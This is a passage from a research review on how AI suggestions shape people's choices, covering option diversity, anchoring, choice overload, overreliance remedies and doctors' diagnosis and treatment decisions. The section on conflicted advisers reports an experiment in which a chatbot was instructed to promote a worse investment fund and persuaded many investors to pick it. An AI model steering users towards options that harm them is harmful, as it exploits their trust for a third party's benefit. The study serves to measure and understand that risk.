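| Difference between items, by embeddings | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent picked popular items from a wide range, which made each person's choices more conventional but also more varied. The personalised agent preserved the differences between people but chose more similar items for each person, because asking twelve times what suits someone best tends to produce similar answers.

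An earlier study by the same team used the Facebook pages that 1,000 people had followed. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages from the same person's list, and the researchers compared its picks with random ones. Distinctiveness again fell less with the personalised agent (by 0.08 standard deviations) than with the generic one (0.21), but the personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more (by 0.31, against 0.21). The studies' results differ on whether a personalised agent makes people more distinctive than they would be alone or slightly less so.

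Distinctiveness here means choosing unpopular items, which is not quite the same as choosing differently from other people. The popularity figures in the catalogue experiment came from outside sources, so if the personalised agents had led everyone to the same obscure documentary, everyone would have scored as highly distinctive. Counting how many items people's lists share would show whether the agents kept people's choices different.

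The catalogue experiment also tested a milder form of AI influence, the order in which items appeared. People saw the catalogue either in random order or ranked by a generic or personalised AI's recommendations. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. Everyone could see all 150 items, so the result may not hold for services that offer thousands, where few people scroll to the end. Still, it suggests that an AI can rank a list of moderate length without narrowing what people pick from it.

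The agents narrowed the selection more when they chose items one at a time instead of all together, and when the personalised agent had the person's past choices of the same kind, such as past film choices when it had to pick films. Yet agents with this information were also better at giving adventurous people more varied selections than cautious people, especially when they chose everything at once.

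### Ways to widen the search

Prompts can make an AI's ideas much more varied. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) compared pools of ideas from GPT-4 with ideas from groups of students, using average cosine similarity, which is lower when ideas are more varied. The most effective prompt used chain of thought, in which the model first lists short titles, then revises them to be more different, and then writes out the ideas. Ideas from this prompt had an average similarity of 0.255, close to the students' 0.243. Other strategies, including one that showed the model earlier top ideas, scored between 0.359 and 0.432.

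Deng and colleagues went further by giving each conversation a different persona. They argue that famous innovators make poor personas because texts often mention them together, so they used ordinary people, such as a "Zumba-loving college student". These personas made the conversations differ more from one another but increased fixation within each one. Adding chain of thought reduced that fixation. Raising the model's randomness setting did not close the gap in diversity between its ideas and people's, but combining personas with chain of thought made its fitness products more diverse than people's, by a measure based on meaning instead of embeddings. The researchers repeated the experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to check that the results did not depend on one model. They compared lists of ideas but did not test what people would choose from them.

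A simpler approach is to use several models. Meincke suggests trying five, although Knowledge at Wharton doesn't report a measurement of the effect. The benefit depends on how much the models' suggestions differ, and Matz and colleagues note that language models often behave very similarly.

Meincke also suggests starting with human ideas before using the AI. The evidence for this is indirect. Leung and Urminsky asked some participants to consider, before searching, how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the difference between those who searched for the benefits of caffeine and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87. Thinking first seems to help, but these participants did not list any options of their own, so it remains unclear how much doing so would help.

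Designers can also broaden a chatbot's answers without requiring anything of the user. In another of Leung and Urminsky's studies, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Some received the most relevant answer, and others received an answer of the same length that covered several perspectives. Those who received the broader answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98, against 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant. The study doesn't show that broader answers make beliefs more accurate, and a balanced answer could mislead people when the evidence strongly favours one side.

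To make people check more, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured figures red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. In a task where the model tended to err, accuracy rose from 26% without colours to 53% with red alone and 58% when high-probability figures were also green. Among people whose first query covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. The researchers had designed the task so that the errors would have low probabilities. Colours would not help with an error to which the model gave a high probability, and green might even discourage checking.

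### When similar choices are a problem

A narrow search does an individual no harm if it includes the best option. It does more harm when people do not yet know what they like, or when their tastes are changing. For example, someone whose agent picks only thrillers may never learn that they would love documentaries.

The owner of a delivery business is no worse off because another owner picked the same SUV. Low collective diversity does not in itself harm the individual, but it can hurt a group that needs only one member to find something good. Suppose ten firms develop different product ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. Suppose an AI then gives them better ideas, with a 15% chance each, but the ten firms end up with only three different ones. The chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.85³ = 39%. The firms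 would need seven different ideas to do better than without the AI.

Similar judgements can also make majority votes less accurate. If five people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five adopt the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 75%.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the AI while readers get a narrower range of stories. Deng and colleagues make the same argument about markets, where people with different needs depend on firms trying different things. Refining products later cannot supply ideas that nobody had. Deng and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers in which AI tools made individual scientists more productive but reduced the range of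 topics scientists studied.

No firm in the example has a reason to give up its 15% chance to help the other nine, and none can see how similar its idea is to theirs. A company that runs its own brainstorming can compare its employees' ideas. To keep those ideas varied, it can give each employee a different persona or model to work with, or collect employees' own ideas before anyone opens a chatbot.

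## Biases in choosing from AI options

A person can choose badly even from a long and varied list of options. The way they receive the AI's help can distort their choice, and so can their assumptions about how the AI works and whose interests it serves.

### Gains, losses and a known best value

*The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023) studied anchoring together with framing, which is the effect of presenting the same outcomes as gains or as losses. The 397 participants searched for the best setting of two on-screen dials. Each dial had 24 positions, giving 576 combinations, and participants could learn a combination's value only by trying it. Neighbouring combinations had similar values, so participants could move step by step towards a peak in value, but half of the tasks had four peaks, only one of which was the highest. Participants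 could stop at any time, and better final settings earned larger bonuses.

Participants did two tasks alone and then two with a simple AI that controlled the right-hand dial. After each participant's move, the AI compared its dial's previous position with a new one and kept one of them. About half of the participants saw positive scores and tried to gain points, while the others saw negative scores and tried to lose fewer. About half of each group also saw an anchor above the dials, which was the best possible score.

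People did slightly worse with the AI than alone (3.61 against 3.72, after an adjustment for how easy each task was), and they tried fewer settings (30.4 against 43.2). The size of these changes depended on the condition:

| Condition | Change in settings tried | Change in adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | −6.1 | −0.03, not significant |
| Losses | −20.0 | −0.19 |
| Best score shown | −6.4 | −0.12 |
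| Best score not shown | −19.1 | −0.09, not significant |

Framing made the clearest difference. People who faced losses searched more than people who faced gains when working alone, and they cut back much more once the AI joined them. Participants mainly did less fine-tuning around promising settings, while the number of jumps to new regions hardly changed. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the AI to do the fine-tuning for them. People who knew the best possible score tried fewer settings than the others when working alone, and they cut back less when working with the AI. This anchor had no detectable effect on how much their scores changed.

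The solo tasks always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. Participants also lost control of one dial to a weak helper, which could lower scores without any bias. The AI examined up to two combinations per turn, so the difference in search between the paired and solo tasks was smaller than the counts suggest. The experiment also does not measure how strongly people anchor on an AI's ranking, the question the model of shortlists left open, because the anchor was a true statement about the best score rather than a suggestion from the AI.

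### Long lists from ChatGPT

Choice overload occurs when having many options makes choosing harder or less satisfying, and researchers often treat 24 or 30 options as enough to cause it. In *Decisions with ChatGPT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked whether it still occurs when ChatGPT supplies the options. In one of their five studies, 315 people in the United States imagined asking ChatGPT for popular songs and saw a screenshot listing 3, 30 or 60. Average satisfaction rose as the list got longer, from 4.74 to 4.97 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, and so did the intention to buy one of the songs (3.32, 3.46 and 3.83). The differences were small, and for satisfaction, only the upward trend was statistically significant.

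Another study compared ChatGPT with a well-travelled friend. Participants imagined a trip to Kyoto and rated how likely they were to visit the recommended places:

| Source | 3 places | 20 places | 70 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.84 | 5.05 | 5.28 |
| Friend | 5.64 | 5.80 | 5.24 |

The longest list put people off when it came from the friend but not when it came from ChatGPT. In a similar comparison with an online travel agency, the intention to visit fell from 5.16 to 4.36 when the agency's list grew from 10 places to 60, but stayed about the same for ChatGPT (4.93 and 5.05). People therefore seem to tolerate long lists better from ChatGPT than from other sources. This is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's summary, which mentions a general preference for ChatGPT. When participants in the last study chose a source for up to 50 places, 15% picked ChatGPT and 69% picked the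 friend.

None of this shows that long lists lead to better choices. Participants rated a list in an imagined situation, but never listened to a song or visited a temple they had chosen. Their satisfaction seems to have come partly from believing that longer lists were more accurate, but a list of sixty songs can look thorough without helping people find the right one.

The formula for added options shows how much people's liking for their choice can differ from its quality. Suppose someone judges ten options with an accuracy of r = 0.6, but r falls to 0.4 when they skim a list of sixty. Their choice would be practically as good with either list, at 0.92σ above the average option with the short list and 0.93σ above it with the long one. Yet they would estimate its value at 2.56σ with the short list and 5.80σ with the long one. If r fell to 0.3, their choice from the long list would be clearly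 worse (0.70σ), but they would rate it even higher (7.73σ).

### Advisers with an interest in the choice

The company that supplies an AI may profit from one of the options. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested this situation in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, using an investment decision in which one option was provably better. Participants received a regular income of 100 units and first decided how much of it to invest in an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B took 6 units from every purchase and 3% of the final value.

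Someone who invests 40 units per period keeps the equivalent of (40 − 2) × 0.91 = 34.6 units from each purchase after provider A's fees and (40 − 6) × 0.97 = 33.0 after provider B's, before any change in the index. Someone who invests all 100 keeps 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. A is better for amounts up to 66 and B for amounts from 67 upwards, whatever the index does. Participants therefore had to weigh both fees to find the worse fund, because it was not always the one with the higher management fee.

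Some participants chose without advice. Others chatted with GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had randomly instructed to promote one of the two providers, or with a human adviser who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular one. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund, compared with 63.7% of those without advice:

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
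|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no owner mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot could prevent most mistakes or cause many more, depending on its instructions. By these figures, investors would do better with the version with no owner than without advice only if it promoted the better fund in more than about 55% of cases. It was also more persuasive than the untrained humans, whether promoting the better fund or the worse one. The comparison with professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors received their advice.

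Disclosing the bank's interest did not help. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice. They did not know which choice would earn the bonus, so they could not tell which way to correct the advice. A more specific warning might work better, although Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment on sponsored products in which explicit labels did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

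Investors who would probably have chosen well without advice were not well protected either. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% of those without advice picked the better fund, but only about 48% did so after a chatbot had promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy is enough to protect investors. However, many of those who chose well without advice may have been lucky. Most investors without advice picked the fund with the lower management fee, even when the other fund was better for the amount they invested. As a result, only 28.1% of those who invested 66 units or less picked the better fund. A chatbot may more easily talk people out of a rule of thumb than out of a calculation they have done themselves.

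Investors sent the chatbot and the human advisers about the same number of messages, rarely more than three, but the chatbot's replies tended to be longer. GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness, giving the chatbot 6.22 out of 9 and the human advisers 4.73. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in success. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, so its ratings may have been biased towards its own style.

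### Expecting the AI to choose as people do

An AI's choices can differ from its user's even when nobody has a conflict of interest. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, examined whether people expect this. Their 300 participants first made nine decisions for real money, such as how much to gamble or to give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in the same situations, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of its average choice. Four of the nine decisions show the pattern:

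| Decision | People's choice | Predicted AI choice | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens out of 100 wagered on a 35% chance to triple them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens out of 100 given to a stranger | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% |

In all nine decisions, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. For every 10 extra tokens a participant gave the stranger in the second decision, they predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. People with more experience of generative AI did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better.

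Users cannot easily correct for the mismatch because its direction varies. GPT-4o gambled less than people in the bet above but more in another, where it wagered 123 of 200 tokens and people wagered 92. Someone who assumes that an AI shares their attitude to risk may also assume that they would have rejected every investment missing from its shortlist.

GPT-4o had no information about the user's preferences and had to answer without reasoning first. A newer assistant that knows its user may match their preferences better, but He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that a better match can leave people worse off. Suppose a user must choose how much to save, and their loss is the square of the difference between the amount they choose and the amount that would suit them best. If they choose a routine amount without studying the case, they lose 1 on average. Suppose they also believe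 that the AI's errors are half their actual size.

If an AI misses the best amount by 2.1, the user expects it to miss by 1.05, for a loss of 1.10, so they keep their routine amount and lose 1. If the AI improves and misses by 1.9, the user expects a loss of only 0.90 and lets it decide, but actually loses 3.61. The improvement makes the user worse off because they now rely on the AI, which still does worse than their routine amount would.

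### Following the AI beyond its ability

People can misjudge an AI's competence as well as its preferences. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, run in the first year after generative AI became publicly available. The paper appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute (2026). One group of consultants worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 and received a short introduction to writing prompts.

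Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports results from an experiment with two kinds of task. One was creating a product and planning its launch, which GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than those without it. In the other task, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail, consultants had to combine information from a spreadsheet and interviews to make a business recommendation. Without AI, 84.5% of them reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

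The "jagged frontier" in the title refers to the uneven boundary of what an AI can do. An AI may perform well on one task and badly on another that looks just as hard, so users have difficulty knowing when to stop trusting it. Today's models might solve this case, but users of any model that is good at most things will have the same difficulty wherever it still fails. Because the researchers picked a task that the AI would get wrong, the loss of about 19 points indicates how much such a failure can hurt performance, not how often failures occur.

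Having an AI explain its recommendations does not necessarily help people spot its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three datasets, with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

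Bansal and colleagues note that explanations had improved results in earlier studies only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team. We would expect this if explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI. Following an AI more often brings people's accuracy closer to the AI's, which helps only if the AI is more accurate than they are. The same effect may explain why written rationales removed the benefit of AI recommendations in the field experiment by Lane and colleagues.

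### Reasons and moral choices

Reasons from an AI can also sway decisions that have no correct answer. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people heard a group give wrong answers before giving their own. In the new version, 165 people in Russia faced 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered alone. The others first heard answers from six actors on a video call, from an AI, or from an AI that gave a sentence or two of justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against the moral norms that participants usually followed. The AI's answers were actually recordings that a researcher played.

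The researchers measured how far participants' answers were from the ones they had heard, so a lower score means more conformity. The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that did not, by 0.31 points (p = 0.001), and the human majority influenced them more than the AI without reasons, by 0.42 points. The difference between the human majority and the AI with reasons was 0.11 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.60), but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

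People seem to have conformed in different ways. Participants answered aloud and also on a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, which suggests that people often agreed only to avoid standing out. In the group whose AI gave reasons, only 2.6% differed. In interviews, some people in that group described the AI as knowledgeable about ethics and said the decision was still their own. Venerina and colleagues suspect that the AI's reasons changed participants' minds, and that such a change could last longer than one made under social pressure.

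Nobody can show that the participants answered wrongly, so this influence is not overreliance in the sense that applies to a diagnosis or a fund. An argument can legitimately change someone's mind about a moral question, but it is worrying that one or two sentences from the AI were enough to move people towards answers that most of them would otherwise have rejected.

### Telling overreliance from sensible reliance

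People who accept most of an AI's suggestions may be overrelying on it, or they may have noticed that it is usually right. Their overall acceptance rate doesn't show which. The number of wrong suggestions they follow doesn't show it either, because anyone who relies on an imperfect AI will sometimes follow one.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Since there are only two answers, anyone who rejects a wrong suggestion ends up with the right answer. Three users respond differently:

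| User | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 74 |
| Rejects selectively | 86 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 92 |

The second user follows fewer wrong suggestions than the first but makes 16 more mistakes, so the second user looks better only if you count overreliance alone. The third user does better than the first because they catch six wrong suggestions and reject only four correct ones. If a person would answer 70 of the questions correctly alone and cannot tell which suggestions are wrong, accepting every suggestion is sensible, even though it produces ten cases of overreliance.

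Researchers therefore need to measure acceptance of right and wrong suggestions separately, and compare the person's results with those of someone who accepts everything. The mix of suggestions also matters, because rejecting the AI's advice will always look wise if an experiment contains only tasks on which the AI fails. Greubel and colleagues tested both cases and found that investors were somewhat selective. When the chatbot with no owner promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose that fund, and when it promoted the worse fund, 65.6% chose the worse one.

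### Deciding first and waiting

A remedy works if it lowers acceptance of wrong suggestions without lowering acceptance of right ones too much. One possible remedy is to have people choose their own answer before they see the AI's, because someone who reads the AI's answer first may never form a judgement that could conflict with it. But people can also become attached to a wrong first answer and reject a correct suggestion, so choosing first could reduce acceptance of right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

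Designers can give people time to form their own judgement first by delaying the AI's suggestion or showing it only on request. Both are examples of *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick acceptance and prompt people to think analytically. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these functions reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong recommendations, significantly more than simple explanations did. That result does not establish whether people kept accepting correct recommendations.

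The devices had two other drawbacks. People tended to trust and like a system less when it helped them perform better, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings might discard the most useful one. The devices also gave the most benefit to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, so people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking may gain the least.

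### Giving a written reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a trial in a university data science course that measured students' acceptance of sound and flawed AI suggestions. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each proposal. Four were sound, and the researchers had the model make the other four flawed in specific ways. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed a structure that did not suit the text.

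The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to do the same and also write a brief reason for each decision. One student in the second group did not finish.

| Share of suggestions accepted | Without reasons | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions | 81% | 86%, not a significant difference |

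Writing reasons led students to accept fewer bad suggestions, across all four kinds of flaw, without reducing how many good ones they accepted. Judging each suggestion separately does not seem to have made students more careful on its own. Among those who did so without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% in a third group that could accept everything at once. Among those who wrote reasons, 16% accepted all eight.

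It is less clear why writing reasons helped. Students who had to write them also spent more time on their decisions, and being asked for reasons may have made them suspect that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues could not separate these explanations, although students who were suspicious in general should have accepted fewer sound suggestions too. Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "it's reasonable", and some repeated the AI's claimed benefits.

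Students who rejected a bad suggestion did not always know what was wrong with it. Only 14 of those who turned down the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 objected only that it was irrelevant or contradicted their hypothesis, and the same objection could lead them to reject a sound counterargument. Recognizing that the theory was invented often required knowledge of the subject, so the people who were already best prepared may benefit most, as with cognitive forcing.

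Half of the suggestions in this trial were flawed, far more than a current AI would normally produce. The value of careful checking depends on that share. If 90 of 100 suggestions were sound and students accepted sound and flawed suggestions at the same rates as in the trial, students who did not write reasons would decide correctly about 76 times and those who wrote them about 83 times. Someone who accepted everything would be right 90 times. At these acceptance rates, and if all wrong decisions are equally serious, writing reasons is better than accepting everything only when fewer than about 81% of the suggestions are sound.

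However, wrong decisions rarely do equal harm. Accepting an invented reference can do much more harm than missing a chance to clarify a paragraph. In the example with 90 sound suggestions, writing reasons is the better policy if accepting a flawed suggestion does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Students might also check less carefully if they rarely met a bad suggestion, which would reduce the benefit.

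Having users write down their reasons may protect them less when an adviser argues for the wrong option, because they can copy its argument. An independent second opinion could work better. Before their experiment, Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to pick the better fund for 1,000 randomly drawn investment amounts, without telling it to promote either fund. It chose correctly 99% of the time. An investor who doubts a bank's chatbot could therefore put the same question to an AI that has no instructions from the bank.

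## Experiments with doctors choosing diagnoses and treatments

Doctors have years of practice at the decisions an AI might help them with. They usually have a few diagnoses or treatments in mind before the AI suggests any, so its options compete with their own. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to present AI advice on treating sepsis: a single plan, a few plans to choose from, and a warning about plans to avoid. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide.

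### One plan, several plans or a warning

Patients with sepsis often have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluids or vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can harm the lungs, so some patients need diuretics to remove it instead. The AI in the experiment chose among twelve plans, which combined four options for fluid (diuretics, no fluid, up to a litre, or more than a litre) with three for vasopressors (none, one, or several).

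For each patient, the AI looked up the 100 most similar cases in a database of intensive-care records and calculated the death rate after each plan. It recommended the plan with the lowest rate. This method can mislead because doctors withdraw vasopressors from patients who are already recovering, which makes withdrawal look safer than it is. The AI compared patients of similar severity, which reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

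Sivaraman and colleagues first applied the AI to the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen in training. They scored survival as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments for changes in severity. They estimated that the AI's plans would have scored 2.97 points more on average than the doctors' actual treatments. In complex cases, where the plausible treatments varied widely, they estimated that the AI's plans would have scored 1.43 points less. That difference was not statistically significant, but the AI's performance relative to the doctors' was significantly worse in complex cases than in other cases.

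The experiment used six complex cases based on real patients. The 228 participating US critical-care physicians each worked on four to six cases and, for each case, chose a treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. These were the AI's twelve plans and a few conditional ones, such as giving some fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. Each physician saw AI advice in the same format in every case except one, chosen at random, which had no AI advice.

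A panel of five specialists, who saw no AI output, had already rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A physician's choice counted as optimal if no treatment for that case had a higher rating. In some cases, up to four treatments tied for the highest rating.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
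|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The last column is a simulation that draws on the choices of unaided physicians. Its result for the single recommendation implies that the AI named an optimal treatment in about two of the six cases. Physicians who saw that recommendation therefore did much better than the AI alone. They also did 9.2 points better than unaided physicians, which would be complementarity, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

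None of the three formats differed significantly from unaided choice. Among the formats, only the single recommendation and the options to avoid differed significantly from each other (p = 0.002). That result looks less secure in the preregistered analysis, which the researchers had committed to before collecting data. This analysis compared the full 1-to-7 ratings instead of the share of optimal choices, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

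The experiment may have been too small to confirm a benefit. Sivaraman and colleagues planned for enough physicians to detect an odds ratio of 1.8 or more, but the odds ratio for a single recommendation compared with unaided choice was 1.69. The data are consistent with both a useful gain and almost none.

### Choosing the plan next to the AI's

Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the good results under poor recommendations to *advice adaptation*, in which a doctor moves towards the AI's plan without fully accepting it. They counted a plan as adjacent to the AI's if it matched on fluid or on vasopressors and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor is an adjacent plan.

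Physicians given a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which is a sign of overreliance. The share choosing the adjacent plans, however, fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, although the rise was not significant on its own (p = 0.09).

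The researchers conclude that physicians adapted selectively, depending on the quality of the advice. But the same pattern could arise without physicians noticing that any advice was poor, if they moved about one step towards every recommendation. When the recommendation was good, nearly half of the unaided physicians chose a plan adjacent to it, so one step would take them to the AI's plan. When it was poor, most unaided physicians chose plans further away, so one step would take them only to an adjacent plan.

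Such a pull improves decisions only if the AI is nearly right, and in these cases it often was. When the recommendation was poor, the odds that an adjacent plan was optimal were 48 times the odds for a more distant one. This ratio is very imprecise (confidence interval 14 to 173), and the researchers added the whole analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data.

A pull towards the AI's option is a form of anchoring, which lowered accuracy in the model of shortlists. It can help in sepsis treatment because doctors can choose a dose between their own and the AI's. A doctor who wants to give a lot of fluid and sees an AI recommend none can settle on a little, which may be better than either extreme. Diagnoses rarely allow this kind of compromise, since there is nothing halfway between pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. Advice adaptation may therefore matter most for doses, timing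 and other decisions with intermediate options.

A single AI recommendation can also lead physicians to options that the AI is unable to offer. None of the AI's twelve plans was conditional, yet for a patient given the pseudonym Margaret, the share of physicians who chose a conditional vasopressor was 24 percentage points higher with the single recommendation than without AI. The recommendation seems to have made them reconsider the case and choose a more cautious version of the AI's plan.

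### Why more options did not help

Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians. Even when the list was poor, the share rose from 1.8% to 17.8%, with no clear shift towards adjacent plans. A list of options to avoid had little effect unless it included a good treatment, which physicians then chose in 4.1% of decisions instead of 15.5%. Before the experiment, there was good reason to expect the less prescriptive formats to work better, because a list is more likely than a single plan to include something good and leaves the doctor to make an independent choice.

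Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that physicians can understand a single recommendation quickly, leaving more attention for the patient, while several options take effort to interpret. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Some who saw options to consider complained of contradictions, and 23 physicians who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do.

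This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the experiment did not measure attention. Only seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case, and five of them were in the group with a single recommendation. Usability ratings did not differ significantly among the three formats. The choice of cases may also have put the lists at a disadvantage. The researchers looked for patients with several very different plausible treatments, so a list of the AI's best options could easily contain conflicting plans.

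Information about several plans can still help a doctor who is already torn between them. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, an earlier study by the same group, observed clinicians using different kinds of AI information. They reasoned most deeply when they had several plausible plans in mind and used the AI to decide among them. One clinician who was deciding between diuretics and no treatment compared the predicted risks and chose diuretics. The AI helped with a choice the clinician was already considering, whereas a list of new options gives a doctor more to evaluate.

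The experiment also shows that compulsory shortlists can worsen decisions when coverage is low. Physicians given two or three options made optimal choices in 47.9% of decisions because they were free to choose something else. In a simulation that limited them to the list, the figure was 31.2%.

### More alternatives can mean more switching

Sivaraman and colleagues based their hopes for the option formats partly on a trial that measured success differently. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors are more likely to abandon an existing plan if they see several alternatives instead of one. The researchers, who included primary care physicians, wrote the alternatives without AI.

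The 402 American physicians in the trial each read two cases. In one, a patient with back pain wanted more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead. In the other, a patient with hip pain was due for referral to a surgeon, and the physician could also try a new anti-inflammatory drug. Half of the physicians saw one alternative drug and the rest saw at least two. The researchers chose the alternatives at random from a list of drugs with similar risks and benefits, so that no particular drug would explain the result.

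Physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62.1% when they saw more than one. This contradicts a well-known experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which adding a second alternative lowered the share of doctors who chose an alternative from 47% to 28%. Apparently, the harder choice made doctors stay with their original plan.

Some increase would occur even if physicians picked at random, because alternatives make up 50% of the options when there is one, 67% when there are two, 75% when there are three and 80% when there are four. In the opioid case, the actual share rose from 30.5% with one alternative to 55.2% with two, but then changed little, at 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped the drugs into one category, and that listing several of them made the category more noticeable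 or looked like an implicit recommendation.

The trial measured how often doctors switched plans, not whether their decisions were better. The researchers designed the cases so that both the existing plan and the alternatives were reasonable, and told the doctors that there was no single right answer. Switching more often is an improvement only when the current plan is worse than the alternative, as it often is with opioids for back pain. An AI that fills a list with variations on one treatment could steer doctors towards that treatment in the same way, whether or not it suits the patient.

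The results of the trial and the sepsis experiment are therefore compatible. Altinger and colleagues' alternatives were all acceptable and similar, so physicians lost little whichever they chose, whereas the sepsis lists often contained conflicting plans, some of them poor.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors who face an unclear illness draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain it. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, measured how an AI changes this list's coverage. They used AMIE, a language model Google had adapted for diagnosis, and 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

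Two of the study's 20 clinicians read each case, and both first wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and medical references, while the other could also question AMIE. The table shows how often the lists included the correct diagnosis and how often they ranked it first. The last column shows the share of lists including the correct diagnosis that ranked it first.

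| List | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis first | First, when on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians before any help | 33.6% | 15.9% | 47% |
| Clinicians after searching | 44.4% | 24.3% | 55% |
| Clinicians after using AMIE | 51.7% | 25.2% | 49% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% | 49% |

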